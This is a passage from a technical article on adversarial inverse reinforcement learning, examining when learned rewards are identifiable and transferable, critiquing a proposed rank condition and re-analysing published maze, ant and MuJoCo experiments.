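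The requirement in Corollary 4 is sufficient but not necessary. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in small environments with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition matrices. If each action can lead to all 16 states, four actions cannot have 16 independent effects, so Corollary 4 doesn't apply. But comparing the other three actions with a₀ in each state gives 48 equations in only 15 unknown differences in value. The three equations from a single state can't determine all these differences, but randomly drawn probabilities almost always make enough of the 48 equations independent, so Corollary 3 still guarantees identification. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes another condition, on the rank of P − I, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities.

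### The score depends on luck

These conditions describe what an observer could learn from the expert's policy. AIRL has to learn it through a discriminator, which generally cannot represent the right answer when transitions are random.

The discriminator classifies transitions (s, a, s'). The expert produces a transition with frequency d_E(s,a)T(s'|s,a) and the policy produces it with frequency d_π(s,a)T(s'|s,a), so the best discriminator is

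d_E T / (d_E T + d_π T) = d_E / (d_E + d_π).

After an action, the environment picks the next state s' in the same way whether the expert or the learned policy chose that action, so the transition probabilities cancel and s' gives no evidence of which one acted. At convergence the ideal score is therefore still log π_E(a|s), whatever s' is. But AIRL's score, g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), changes with s' unless h is equal at all the states that a single action can lead to. If every action can lead to every state, h would have to be constant, and the score would then be the same for all actions in a given state.

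Fu and colleagues suggest viewing the score in random environments as a "single-sample estimate" of the advantage. If g = r and h = V*, the score's average over next states is A*(s,a). Being correct on average is enough for the policy, which maximises an expected sum of rewards and so averages out the randomness, but not for the discriminator, because its loss is not linear in the score.

To see the effect, suppose the policy already matches the expert, and let ℓ = f − log π_E be the discriminator's log-odds for a transition. Expert and policy now produce every transition equally often, so the loss is the average of

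log(1 + e^ℓ) + log(1 + e^−ℓ) ≈ 2 log 2 + ℓ²/4.

Training the discriminator is therefore close to a least-squares fit of the score to log π_E(a|s). For a given state and action, the average squared error is the square of the average error plus γ² times the variance of h(s'). Kang describes the same problem for the soft Bellman equation, where a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of the error but a biased estimate of its square. With g = r and h = V*, the average error is zero, but the variance remains. The discriminator can reduce this variance by making h flatter, even though this makes the average score wrong.

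A small example shows how large the bias can be. An agent has two states, L and R. At each step it chooses which state to be in next and succeeds with probability 0.8. Otherwise it ends up in the other state. The true reward is 2 in L and 0 in R, and γ = 0.9. Each state has two independent actions and two possible successors, and the two states are linked, so the reward is identifiable by Corollary 4. The expert chooses L 75% of the time.

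With the correct g and h, and a policy that matches the expert, the discriminator's output should always be 0.5. Instead, it is 0.59 when an agent chooses L and reaches it, and 0.19 when the agent chooses L and slips. Slipping therefore counts as evidence that the agent is not the expert, although the expert slips just as often. Minimising the exact loss gives a g and h that differ from the correct ones.

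| | Reward in L minus reward in R | Optimal policy chooses L |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 75% |
| Best discriminator when the policy matches the expert | 0.61 | 58% |
| Discriminator and policy each optimal given the other | 0.96 | 63% |

The second row shows that training would not stay at the expert's policy if it got there, because the discriminator would learn a reward that drives the policy away. The last row shows the equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the discriminator would change with further training, counting visits to states without discounting. The learned reward difference there is less than half the true one, and more data would not correct it. The bias shrinks slowly as slips become rarer. If the agent slips 5% of the time, the best discriminator against a policy that matches the expert's still gives a difference of 1.44 instead of 2.

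The learned reward still ranks L above R, so an agent without an entropy bonus would make the right choice. In a larger environment, values may shrink more in noisier regions, which could change the ranking too. However, Fu and colleagues report that AIRL recovered the true reward in their environments with random transition matrices. This is hard to reconcile with the bias unless most transitions there were nearly deterministic, or the implementation averaged over next states, which is easy when the states fit in a table.

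Letting the reward term depend on the action removes the misfit, because h can then be constant and g(s,a) can equal log π_E(a|s). In a deterministic environment, this is only one of many solutions. With random transitions, h must have the same value at all the states that an action taken in a given state can lead to. If these groups of states overlap enough to connect the whole environment, h must be constant everywhere. The learned reward g is then the log of the expert's policy, up to a constant, and this reward does not transfer.

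### Averaging the shaping term over a learned model

The direct remedy is to replace h(s') by its average over next states. An engineer with a simulator that can return to a given state could sample several next states for each action and average h over them. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* instead learns a transition model T̂ and uses the score

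f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T̂(s'|s,a) φ(s') − φ(s),

where R is the reward term and φ takes the place of h. The paper calls the method Model-Enhanced IRL. Its transition model is an ensemble of seven neural networks that predict a Gaussian distribution over the next state, and training updates this model alongside the discriminator and the policy. The model also generates short artificial trajectories, four steps long, as extra training data for the policy.

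In the example with L and R, averaging removes the bias completely if the reward term depends only on state. The expert's log-odds for choosing L are 1.08, and the averaged score can match them only if 0.9 × 0.6 × [φ(L) − φ(R)] = 1.08. So φ(L) − φ(R) = 2, and the reward difference is also 2. More generally, if T̂ is exact, training converges, and Corollary 3's condition holds in place of linked states, the proof of Theorem C.1 still works, so R equals the true reward up to a constant. The econirl documentation also states that averaging h does not remove the need for a condition that rules out non-constant potentials.

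Model-Enhanced IRL lacks this guarantee because its reward term depends on the action and can compensate for any choice of φ. The paper proves that the averaged shaping term leaves the optimal policy unchanged under all dynamics, but only if the average uses the dynamics the agent is acting in. If the average still uses T̂ from the training environment, the score depends on that environment as much as any action-dependent shaping does.

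### The error bounds

The paper bounds the effect of an imperfect transition model. Suppose T̂ differs from the true dynamics by at most ε in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Theorem 4 states that for every reward R that explains the expert under the true dynamics, some reward R̂ explains the expert under T̂ and satisfies

‖R − R̂‖ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · |S| · ε · R_max,

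where |S| is the number of states and R_max is the largest absolute reward. The proof gives both rewards the same value function V, so that they differ only by γ Σ_s' [T̂(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a)] V(s'), and V is at most R_max/(1 − γ).

The factor |S| makes the bound infinite for a robot, whose states are continuous, but 2 can replace it because the absolute differences in probability add up to at most 2ε. With γ = 0.9, a model error of 0.01 and rewards between −1 and 1, the original bound for 16 states is 1.44 and the improved bound is 0.18. At γ = 0.99 the improved bound rises to 1.98, almost the largest possible difference between two rewards in this range, which is 2.

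Theorem 4 also requires the model to be accurate for every state and action, but the paper's assumption limits only the average error over the states visited. The theorem proves only that a reward close to R exists, and adversarial training could instead find one of the many other rewards that explain the expert.

Theorem 5 turns this into a performance bound that grows with ε/(1 − γ)² and again contains |S|. It compares the value of the optimal policy in the real environment with the value of the new policy in the learned model, measured by the learned reward. A small difference between these values would not by itself show that the new policy does well in the real environment.

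### Experiments with added noise

The experiments test imitation in the same environment as the demonstrations, with no later change in dynamics. They use five MuJoCo control tasks, with and without Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 that the agent cannot observe. The baselines include discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), an adversarial imitation method that reuses old data and has no shaping term. In the three harder tasks, AIRL trained for 10 million steps, while DAC and Model-Enhanced IRL trained for 1 million. The table gives the best return each method reached in those tasks.

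| Task | Demonstrations | AIRL | DAC | Model-Enhanced IRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, noisy | 10 | 2,092 | 1,000 | 2,408 | 1,786 |
| Hopper, noisy | 1,000 | 2,744 | 2,007 | 2,859 | 1,516 |
| Hopper, no noise | 1,000 | 3,386 | 3,482 | 3,507 | 3,263 |
| HalfCheetah, noisy | 10 | 464 | 10 | 889 | 1,567 |
| HalfCheetah, noisy | 1,000 | 709 | 1,046 | 1,163 | 1,114 |
| HalfCheetah, no noise | 1,000 | 3,238 | 10,102 | 6,510 | 13,499 |
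| Walker2d, noisy | 10 | 1,170 | 101 | 2,509 | 3,109 |
| Walker2d, noisy | 1,000 | 3,051 | 3,531 | 3,498 | 3,269 |
| Walker2d, no noise | 1,000 | 3,624 | 4,655 | 4,397 | 4,521 |

Model-Enhanced IRL outperforms AIRL in every row while using a tenth as many steps. With 10 demonstrations, its return is about twice AIRL's in HalfCheetah and Walker2d. This is useful evidence that the method is efficient, but weaker evidence that averaging over next states is the reason.

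With 1,000 demonstrations, AIRL doesn't fall further behind Model-Enhanced IRL when there is noise. In HalfCheetah, Model-Enhanced IRL gets 2.0 times AIRL's return without noise and 1.6 times with it. In Walker2d the ratios are 1.2 and 1.1, and in Hopper both are about 1.04. If the sampled shaping term were AIRL's main handicap, noise should have widened the gap. The AIRL baseline may not even have been affected by the misfit, because the paper's baselines came partly from the imitation library, where the reward term depends on the action by default.

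An ablation on noisy Hopper with 1,000 demonstrations tests the new score without the artificial trajectories. DAC reached 2,007, the new score alone reached 2,695, and the full method reached 2,799. The score therefore seems to account for most of the improvement over DAC, though AIRL had reached 2,744 on the same task with more steps. There is no comparison with a version of the same method that uses h(s') from a single sampled next state instead of the average, which would show whether the averaging itself helps.

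Another ablation varied the size of the transition model in noisy HalfCheetah. As the networks grew from 8 to 32 units per layer, the model's error fell and returns rose. Beyond that size, returns levelled off. In HalfCheetah without noise, DAC did much better than Model-Enhanced IRL, which the paper also attributes to model error.

The last test used two Atari games in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose. After 400,000 steps and with 10 demonstrations, Model-Enhanced IRL scored 323 in Space Invaders, against 148 for a version of AIRL adapted to images and 446 for the expert. In BattleZone it scored 14,400, against 1,200 for the adapted AIRL and 22,300 for the expert. Model-Enhanced IRL used a recurrent model that learns to compress and predict the images, so part of its lead may come from better image processing.

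## The rank condition proposed as a replacement for decomposability

The kernel condition of Cao and colleagues settles when demonstrations identify a state-only reward, but checking it requires the transition matrix of every action. Yangchun Zhang and co-authors propose a condition on a single matrix in two papers from 2024. In the first, Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state that AIRL can extract a disentangled reward if

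rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where P is the transition matrix of the training environment, I the identity matrix and |S| the number of states. The second paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considers decomposability "overly idealized". It presents the rank condition as necessary as well as sufficient, and argues that large environments nearly always satisfy it.

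Zhang withdrew *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in October 2024, seven months after posting it. The public listing gives no reason. The second paper keeps the rank condition.

### Averaging over the expert's actions

The argument starts from the equation behind Theorem 5.1, for two state-only rewards, r and r', that fit the same expert and whose soft value functions differ by f:

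r'(s) − r(s) = γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) f(s') − f(s).

Zhang and co-authors average this equation over the expert's actions. The left side stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the action. On the right, the averaged transition probabilities form the matrix P, whose entries give the probability that the expert goes from one state to another in one step. With b(s) = r'(s) − r(s), the result is

(γP − I) f = b.

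As γ approaches 1, the matrix approaches P − I. Each row of P sums to 1, so P − I maps every constant function to zero, and its rank is at most |S| − 1. If the rank is exactly |S| − 1, P − I maps only constant functions to zero. The equation then determines f up to a constant, and adding a constant to f changes the reward only by a constant. Zhang and co-authors conclude that the reward is identified.

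This approach has two advantages. The derivation of the averaged equation is valid for random transitions, unlike the proof of Theorem 5.1, and the rank condition has a simple meaning. By a standard result on Markov chains, the number of independent functions with Pf = f equals the number of "recurrent groups", sets of states that the agent can never leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. The rank condition therefore holds exactly when there is one recurrent group.

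In a revision of the first paper, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) call the condition untestable but feasible. "Untestable" seems too pessimistic, because an entropy-regularised expert takes every action with positive probability, so a map of the environment is enough to check the condition, even without the probabilities. A maze satisfies the condition if the agent can get from every cell to every other.

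### Why large random environments pass

The second paper treats P as unknown and draws each of its rows uniformly from all probability distributions over next states, which is called a "flat Dirichlet" prior. It then studies the singular values of P − I, which measure how much the matrix stretches or shrinks functions in different directions. The rank of P − I is the number of singular values above zero.

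One singular value of P − I is always zero, because P − I maps constant functions to zero. The paper's Theorem 2 states that, with high probability, all the others are within |S|^(−1/4) of 1. This bound is 0.18 for 900 states and 0.14 for 2,500, the two sizes the paper simulates. P − I therefore nearly preserves the size of any function that averages to zero, so the system is well conditioned as well as solvable.

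This is because a row drawn from this prior is spread over all the states. Each entry of P is 1/|S| on average, and the matrix of random deviations from this average can stretch a function by a factor of at most about 2/√|S|, which is 0.07 for 900 states. P is therefore close to the matrix with 1/|S| in every entry, which replaces a function by its mean. Subtracting the identity from that matrix gives a matrix with one singular value of 0 and all the others equal to 1.

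The rank can be found without random matrix theory. Under the flat prior, every entry of P is positive with probability 1, so the agent can get from any state to any other in a single step. The states therefore form one recurrent group, so the rank is |S| − 1 for any number of states.

The theorem adds information about conditioning, but for environments unlike those in which AIRL is used. In the theorem's environments with 900 states, the most likely next state has an average probability of about 0.8%. In a maze with 900 cells, an agent can reach at most its own cell and four neighbours in one step, so at least 895 entries in each row of the transition matrix are zero. The paper extends its proof to obstacles, which it represents by setting entries to zero, but only if they affect few rows compared with the number of states. In its maze simulations, the singular values move further from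 1 as the barriers widen. The paper lists more extensive prior information as future work.

The difference can be large. If an agent moves at random around a ring of 900 cells, one cell left or right at each step, the rank is still 899, but the smallest nonzero singular value is about 0.00002.

### What the average leaves out

The original system has one equation for each action in each state. Averaging keeps only one equation per state and discards the requirement that all actions give the same value of r'(s) − r(s). The proofs of Theorem 5.1 and of Cao and colleagues' conditions use this requirement to rule out other rewards.

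When γ is below 1, the averaged equation does not rule out any state-only reward r', even one that would produce completely different behaviour. Applying γP to a function reduces its largest absolute value to at most γ times what it was, so γP − I is invertible whatever the rank of P − I. The equation therefore has exactly one solution f for every b, and so for every choice of r'.

Setting γ to 1 changes little. If P − I has rank |S| − 1, the equation has a solution whenever the expert's long-run average reward is the same under r and r'. Adding a constant to r' can make these averages equal, so the equation still permits every state-only reward, up to a constant.

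Under the rank condition, two known rewards determine the difference between their value functions up to a constant. But b is unknown in IRL, and knowing it would require already knowing how the learned reward differs from the true one.

### Environments the condition misjudges

In the earlier environment with states X, Y and Z, both actions lead to each state with probability 1/3. Every entry of P is therefore 1/3, so P − I has −2/3 on the diagonal and 1/3 elsewhere. Its singular values are 1, 1 and 0, the pattern that Theorem 2 predicts for large random environments. The rank is 2, so the rank condition holds.

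Yet demonstrations there cannot distinguish a reward of 1 only in X from a reward of 1 only in Z. With the states ordered X, Y, Z, these rewards differ by b = (−1, 0, 1), and f = (1, 0, −1) solves the averaged equation for every γ. This f is not constant, and the reward is not identified.

The condition can also fail to detect ambiguity when actions matter and transitions are deterministic. In the environment with S, A and B and no stay action, the agent can reach any state from any other, so the rank condition holds even though the reward is not identified.

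The opposite error occurs in an example from Zhang, Liu and colleagues with two absorbing states, which the agent can never leave, and a third state that leads to all three, including itself. The third state is like a hallway H with one-way doors to two rooms, R₁ and R₂. Only the row of P − I for H is non-zero, so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2.

Suppose the agent has three deterministic actions in H (enter R₁, enter R₂ or wait) and only one action once it is in a room. All three states are successors of H, so they are linked, and Cao and colleagues' Corollary 4 implies that the reward is identifiable.

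The calculation is short. Let γ = 0.9 and let the true rewards be −1 in H, 0.2 in R₁ and 0 in R₂. From H, the expert enters R₁ 58% of the time, enters R₂ 10% of the time and waits 32% of the time. Using unrounded frequencies, the log-ratio for the two rooms is 1.8, so V(R₁) − V(R₂) = 1.8/0.9 = 2. Comparing waiting with entering R₂ similarly gives V(H) − V(R₂) = 1.34. An observer who sets V(R₂) = 0 then obtains

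- r(R₁) = 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2
- r(R₂) = 0
- r(H) = log 0.58 + 1.34 − 0.9 × 2 = −1

and any other choice of V(R₂) shifts all three rewards by the same amount. The observer does need several episodes that start in H, since each one soon ends up in a room.

The averaged equation does not show this because Pf = f has a non-constant solution, the probability that the expert ends up in R₁. This f is 1 in R₁, 0 in R₂ and 0.86 in H. The separate equations for the three actions exclude it because they require f to have the same value in both rooms and the hallway.

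The table compares the rank condition with the correct answer in these and earlier environments.

| Environment | Rank of P − I | Rank condition | State-only reward identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state cycle | 1 of 1 needed | holds | no |
| S, A and B, no stay action | 2 of 2 | holds | no |
| S, A and B, stay action in S | 2 of 2 | holds | yes |
| Both actions lead to X, Y and Z with probability 1/3 | 2 of 2 | holds | no |
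| Safe action to Z, gamble on X or Y | 2 of 2 | holds | no |
| Hallway and two rooms | 1 of 2 | fails | yes |

The rank condition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary.

### When the rank condition does guarantee recovery

A version of the result is correct if every state has an action that leaves the agent in place. The transition matrix of this stay action is I, so it can serve as the reference action a₀ in Cao and colleagues' condition. If a potential Φ cannot be detected from demonstrations, its expected value after every action must then equal its value in the current state, that is, T(a)Φ = Φ. Averaging over the expert's actions gives PΦ = Φ. If P − I has rank |S| − 1, only a constant Φ satisfies this equation, so the state-only reward is identified up to a constant.

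This works for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, and the other actions can have random outcomes. It extends the observation by Fu and colleagues that adding a stay action everywhere makes an ergodic environment decomposable. The rank condition is not necessary even in this case, since the agent can stay in all three states of the hallway example.

We can also repair the conclusion about large random environments by drawing a separate transition matrix for each of two actions from the flat prior, instead of drawing one matrix P. The difference between the matrices then has rank |S| − 1 with probability 1, as Cao and colleagues' condition requires. The reward is therefore identifiable, but not for the reason the paper gives.

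But it would be hard to estimate. Suppose an environment with 900 states is drawn in this way, the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across states, and γ = 0.9. The log-odds between the two actions are then typically about 0.04, so the expert chooses the better one about 51% of the time. Under this prior, each action's transitions are spread over all the states, so the choice of action makes almost no difference, even though the singular values of P − I stay close to 1.

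On Reward Transferability attributes poor transfer to the training variance of the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL, not to AIRL itself. This does not follow from the rank condition, because a reward can be unidentifiable in an environment that satisfies the condition. Only the paper's experiments can support its proposal to use one policy optimiser while learning the reward and another in the test environment.

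Even an exact rank condition would not show how much estimation error the reward can tolerate. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two states and two experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics. A rank condition for two experts holds as long as one action in one state changes a transition probability by any β > 0. But when β is small, both experts are also approximately optimal for a wrong reward. A policy optimised for that wrong reward in a third environment loses about 4.81 in return under the true reward, which is at most 1 per step.

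## The original transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues used the same design for all their transfer tests. They trained an expert on a known reward and hid that reward from the IRL algorithm. Since they knew the true reward, they could use it to score the policy trained on the learned reward in the test environment, and could compare that policy with an "oracle" trained directly on the true reward there.

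### Small random environments

The simplest tests used randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The agent started in state 1 and received a reward of 1 whenever it took an action from state 0, so the true reward depended only on state. Policies came from soft value iteration, which solves the soft Bellman equations by repeated substitution.

Fu and colleagues ran AIRL once with a reward term that depended only on the state and once with one that also depended on the action. They plotted both learned rewards beside the true reward, with all three shifted to the same mean. The state-only version recovered the true reward, while the state-action version recovered a shaped advantage. Under a new transition matrix, the policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, but the policy trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than random choice.

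The state-action reward failed, as the theory predicts, because it makes a new agent repeat the expert's choices. If the new transition matrix is unrelated to the old one, those choices are on average no better than any others.

The success of the state-only reward is harder to explain. These environments have random transitions, which put them outside Theorem C.1 and bias AIRL's discriminator towards smaller differences in reward. This bias may not be visible in the plot, and Fu and colleagues report no numerical error for the recovered reward. It may not have affected the transfer test either, if the entropy bonus was small. Only one state carries a reward, so an agent without an entropy bonus would behave the same whether it learned a reward of 1 or 0.5 for that state.

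The results depend heavily on how Fu and colleagues drew the transition matrices, which they describe only as random. If they drew each row uniformly from all probability distributions over the 16 states, a soft-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1 would be in state 0 on about 6.5% of steps, compared with 6.3% for an agent acting at random. Even an agent without an entropy bonus would reach only about 13%. A clear difference between good and random policies therefore suggests that either the transitions were closer to deterministic, which would also have reduced the discriminator's bias, or the entropy bonus was small.

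### A moved wall and a disabled ant

The other two transfer tests used continuous control. In the first, a point mass has to reach a goal on the far side of a wall. It must go around the wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called an "ant" has to run forwards. For the test, Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank its two front legs.

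The table gives the mean score over five runs, where higher is better. GAN-GCL is the version of the algorithm whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories. For GAIL, Fu and colleagues moved the trained policy to the test environment without further training.

| Method | Input to the learned reward | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
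| GAN-GCL | state | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy transfer | none | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Oracle (true reward) | none | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of AIRL, because both agents trained from scratch in the test environment. The GAIL policy was copied over with no chance to adapt, so its failure alone would prove little. The AIRL agent with the state-action reward did about as badly as the GAIL policy, despite its new training. In the maze, Fu and colleagues found that this reward encouraged the agent to take its old path, which was now blocked.

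GAN-GCL's state-only reward also failed to transfer, but this is weak evidence against restricting rewards to states. Fu and colleagues report that GAN-GCL performed poorly even in the original tasks, so it probably hadn't learned a good reward to transfer.

On a scale where the copied GAIL policy scores 0% and the oracle 100%, state-only AIRL reached 98% in the maze task and 51% in the ant task. Even so, the disabled ant learned a gait that was not in the demonstrations, so copying the expert's actions would not have produced it. The original ant runs sideways, while the disabled one first turns and then crawls on its hind legs. The AIRL paper describes it as turning to face forwards, whereas Fu, Luo and Levine write on their project website that it turns around and crawls backwards.

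The ant's lower score could mean that the learned reward was wrong or that the new policy optimised it poorly. Scoring the oracle's policy on the learned reward would help distinguish these explanations. If the oracle's policy scored higher than the AIRL agent's, the optimiser would have missed a better policy, and if it scored lower, the learned reward would be higher for the worse behaviour. Fu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

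The original results also include no measure of variation between the five runs. A later rerun of both tasks in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gave state-only AIRL scores of −8.07 ± 0.50 and 175.5 ± 27.3. With variation of this size, the gap of 0.37 between AIRL and the oracle in the maze could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the two versions of AIRL is too large to be.

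Fu and colleagues chose their hyperparameters by grid search but did not state which score they used to select them. If they used scores from the test environments, the results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because an engineer who needs IRL doesn't have the true reward needed to compute those scores.

### What the restriction costs in imitation

Fu and colleagues also tested imitation without any change in dynamics, which they compare to "testing on the training set". Each method received 50 demonstrations. The tasks were to control a pendulum and to move three simulated robots: the ant with all four legs working, a swimmer, and a two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah. The main version of AIRL used a state-action reward because the reward did not have to transfer to new dynamics.

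| Task | Random actions | GAN-GCL | GAIL | AIRL, state-action | AIRL, state-only | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −654.5 | −261.5 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Ant | −108.1 | 460.6 | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | −11.5 | −10.6 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | −988.4 | −670.7 | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | 1,811.2 |

State-action AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well. AIRL scored 12% higher on Half-Cheetah and 9% lower on the ant. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that imitation through IRL is less efficient than learning the policy directly. The results show that AIRL's special discriminator reduced performance little in these tasks, but Fu and colleagues did not vary the number of demonstrations, so the experiment does not show whether the two methods would still perform about equally well with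 fewer.

GAN-GCL's trajectory-level discriminator overfitted and gave the policy a poor learning signal. The method came close to the others only on the pendulum, and on the swimmer it did no better than random actions.

State-only AIRL scored below state-action AIRL in all four tasks. The difference was small for the pendulum and the swimmer, but on Half-Cheetah the score fell from 1,839.8 to 891.9. On a scale where random actions score 0% and the expert scores 100%, it fell from 101% to 67%. A designer who expects the dynamics to stay the same has good reason to let the reward depend on actions as well as state.

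### Action costs in the true rewards

One likely reason for the poor result on Half-Cheetah is that its true reward depends on the action. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation, which describes the standard version of the task, defines the reward as forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared actions. The Farama Foundation also lists a control cost and a contact cost in the standard ant's reward.

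Fu and colleagues do not print the reward formulas they used, and they modified the ant, so the standard definitions are only a guide. But their scores also suggest that the reward penalized movement. They write that the alternative methods "fail to move forward at all" with the disabled ant, and these methods score between −41 and −59. If the reward were forward speed alone, an ant that stayed in place would score 0, so these ants must have either drifted backwards or been penalized for their movements.

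A point mass shows why AIRL's score cannot represent such a cost when g depends only on state. Suppose a force a changes the velocity from v to v' = v + δa in a time step of length δ. The squared force is then

a² = (v' − v)²/δ² = (v'² − 2vv' + v²)/δ².

The score g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) can represent v² through g(s) and h(s), and v'² through h(s'), but it cannot represent the product vv', which depends on both states. The discriminator therefore cannot match the expert exactly, even under deterministic dynamics, and the misfit can distort g. This is consistent with the drop on Half-Cheetah, although the linear form of g could also have contributed.

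During transfer, a reward that cannot penalise effort may lead the disabled ant to use larger forces than it should, which would lower its true score. This could explain some of the gap between 130.3 and 315.5, but the AIRL paper gives only total scores, and separate figures for speed and effort would be needed to show how much.

The true reward in the original maze may also depend on the action. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) describes the true reward in its Point Maze task as a function of the current state and action. State-only AIRL nearly matched the oracle in the original maze, so any action cost there did little harm.

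None of the three transfer tests clearly satisfies all the conditions of Theorem C.1. The small environments have random transitions, the ant's reward probably includes action costs, and the simple model of a point mass fails the decomposability condition. The successes therefore serve more as evidence that AIRL can work outside the theorem's conditions than as a test of the theorem.

### The linear reward term

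Using a linear function for g in the continuous tasks may also have helped the reward to transfer. In the maze, the expert always passes the wall on the left, so its demonstrations do not include the route on the right, which the agent needs later. If the policy wanders to the right early in training, the discriminator learns that those positions are not typical of the expert, and a flexible g could assign them low rewards.

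A linear g cannot do this. If it depends only on the coordinates x and y, for example, it has the form

g(x,y) = w₁x + w₂y + b,

which is a sloping plane. The plane can slope towards the goal, but it can't contain a valley on the right of the wall or a ridge along the old path. Rewards on the unvisited side follow from those on the visited side. Fu and colleagues point to the small amount of shaping in their plot of the learned maze reward as the reason it transfers well. A plane leaves little room for shaping in the first place.

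The linear form of the reward may also have helped in the ant task. A linear reward can transfer if it gives a large positive weight to forward speed and small weights to everything else. It cannot reward particular combinations of joint angles, so it cannot describe a complicated gait. This suits the task because the true reward, apart from any action costs, has the same simple form, and a reward that isn't tied to one gait is more likely to work after the robot's body changes.

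The comparison between the two versions of AIRL does not settle how much of the effect is due to linearity. Fu and colleagues list a linear g for AIRL without distinguishing the two versions. If the state-action version also used one, the action could only add a term u·a, which rewards the same direction of force everywhere in the maze. In the simple point mass,

u·a = u·(v' − v)/δ,

so this term is the change in a linear function of velocity. Such a reward can't store a path around the left side of the wall, yet Fu and colleagues report that the state-action reward led the agent back to its old path. This suggests that the state-action version used a more flexible function. In that case, the two versions differed in the form of g as well as in its input, and either difference could explain why only one transferred.

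Testing a state-only g with the same kind of neural network as h would separate the two explanations, but the transfer results don't include that version. The small random environments provide some evidence that linearity isn't essential, because g was a table with a free entry for every state and the state-only reward still transferred. However, each of those environments had only 16 states, and an agent acting at random would soon visit all of them unless some were very hard to reach. In the maze, by contrast, the learned reward had to be right in places where the expert never went.

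## Later tests of transfer and the dispute over the policy optimiser

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) includes a maze test in which a neural network represents a state-only g. The paper is mainly about measuring the distance between two rewards, which required rewards of varying quality. These came from AIRL, from regression on labels from the true reward, and from comparisons between pairs of short trajectories. New policies were then trained from scratch on each reward, in the original maze and in the maze with the moved wall. The table gives their average true return over nine runs, and the return of the policy that AIRL trained alongside the reward.

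| Reward | AIRL's own policy, training maze | New policy, training maze | New policy, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | none | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on labels | none | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | none | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's own policies did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. But a new policy trained on the same state-only reward in the same maze scored −27.3, so the reward had already failed before the wall was moved.

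This isn't a fair ranking of the methods. Regression and comparisons used labels computed from the true reward, and their settings were tuned while AIRL's stayed close to the defaults. But AIRL's result is the best of five runs, which favours it. The other rows show that the optimiser could find a good policy in both mazes when the reward was right.

The best score against a fixed policy includes a correction for how often the expert (ρ_E) and the policy (ρ_π) visit each state, which helps explain the failure. If the true reward is state-only, the dynamics are deterministic and all states are linked, this correction goes into the reward term:

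g(s) = r(s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)) + constant.

For example, if the policy spends 4% of its time in a state where the expert spends 1%, g is 1.39 too low there. Once the policy matches the expert, the error disappears in the states they visit. Training no longer corrects g in the other states, because neither the policy nor the expert visits them. A new policy that starts by acting at random will visit those states. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* similarly suggests that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions AIRL's own policy made and wrong on those made by a policy starting from scratch.

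Fu and colleagues used a linear g, which could not store separate errors for separate parts of the maze. In this test, both g and h were networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. The failure supports the view that the linear form contributed to the original success, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. For example, AIRL trained for only 1 million steps here, whereas *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the maze reward as learned only after 4 million.

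### Measuring the error without training a policy

The distance that the paper proposes, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes potential shaping. It replaces each reward R(s,a,s') with

R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')],

where S, A and S' are independent random draws of a state, an action and another state. Because the draws ignore the environment's dynamics, this cancels shaping written with the next state but not shaping hidden in the action. EPIC then computes the correlation c between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − c)/2), which runs from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for perfectly opposed ones.

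On a mixture of random and expert behaviour in the training maze, the distance from the true reward was 0.026 for regression, 0.057 for comparisons, 0.404 for state-only AIRL and 0.894 for state-action AIRL. Inverting the formula gives correlations with the true reward of about 1.00, 0.99, 0.67 and −0.60 respectively. The negative correlation means that, after the adjustment, the state-action reward tended to be higher where the true reward was lower.

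A small EPIC distance in the training environment does not guarantee transfer. In the three-state environment without a stay action, the distance between the true reward and the action-dependent reward r' is 0 when measured on the training transitions with states and actions drawn uniformly. On the transitions that occur after the swap, the distance is 1. Anyone using EPIC to predict transfer therefore needs to include transitions that could occur in the test environment.

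### Mixed results from other implementations

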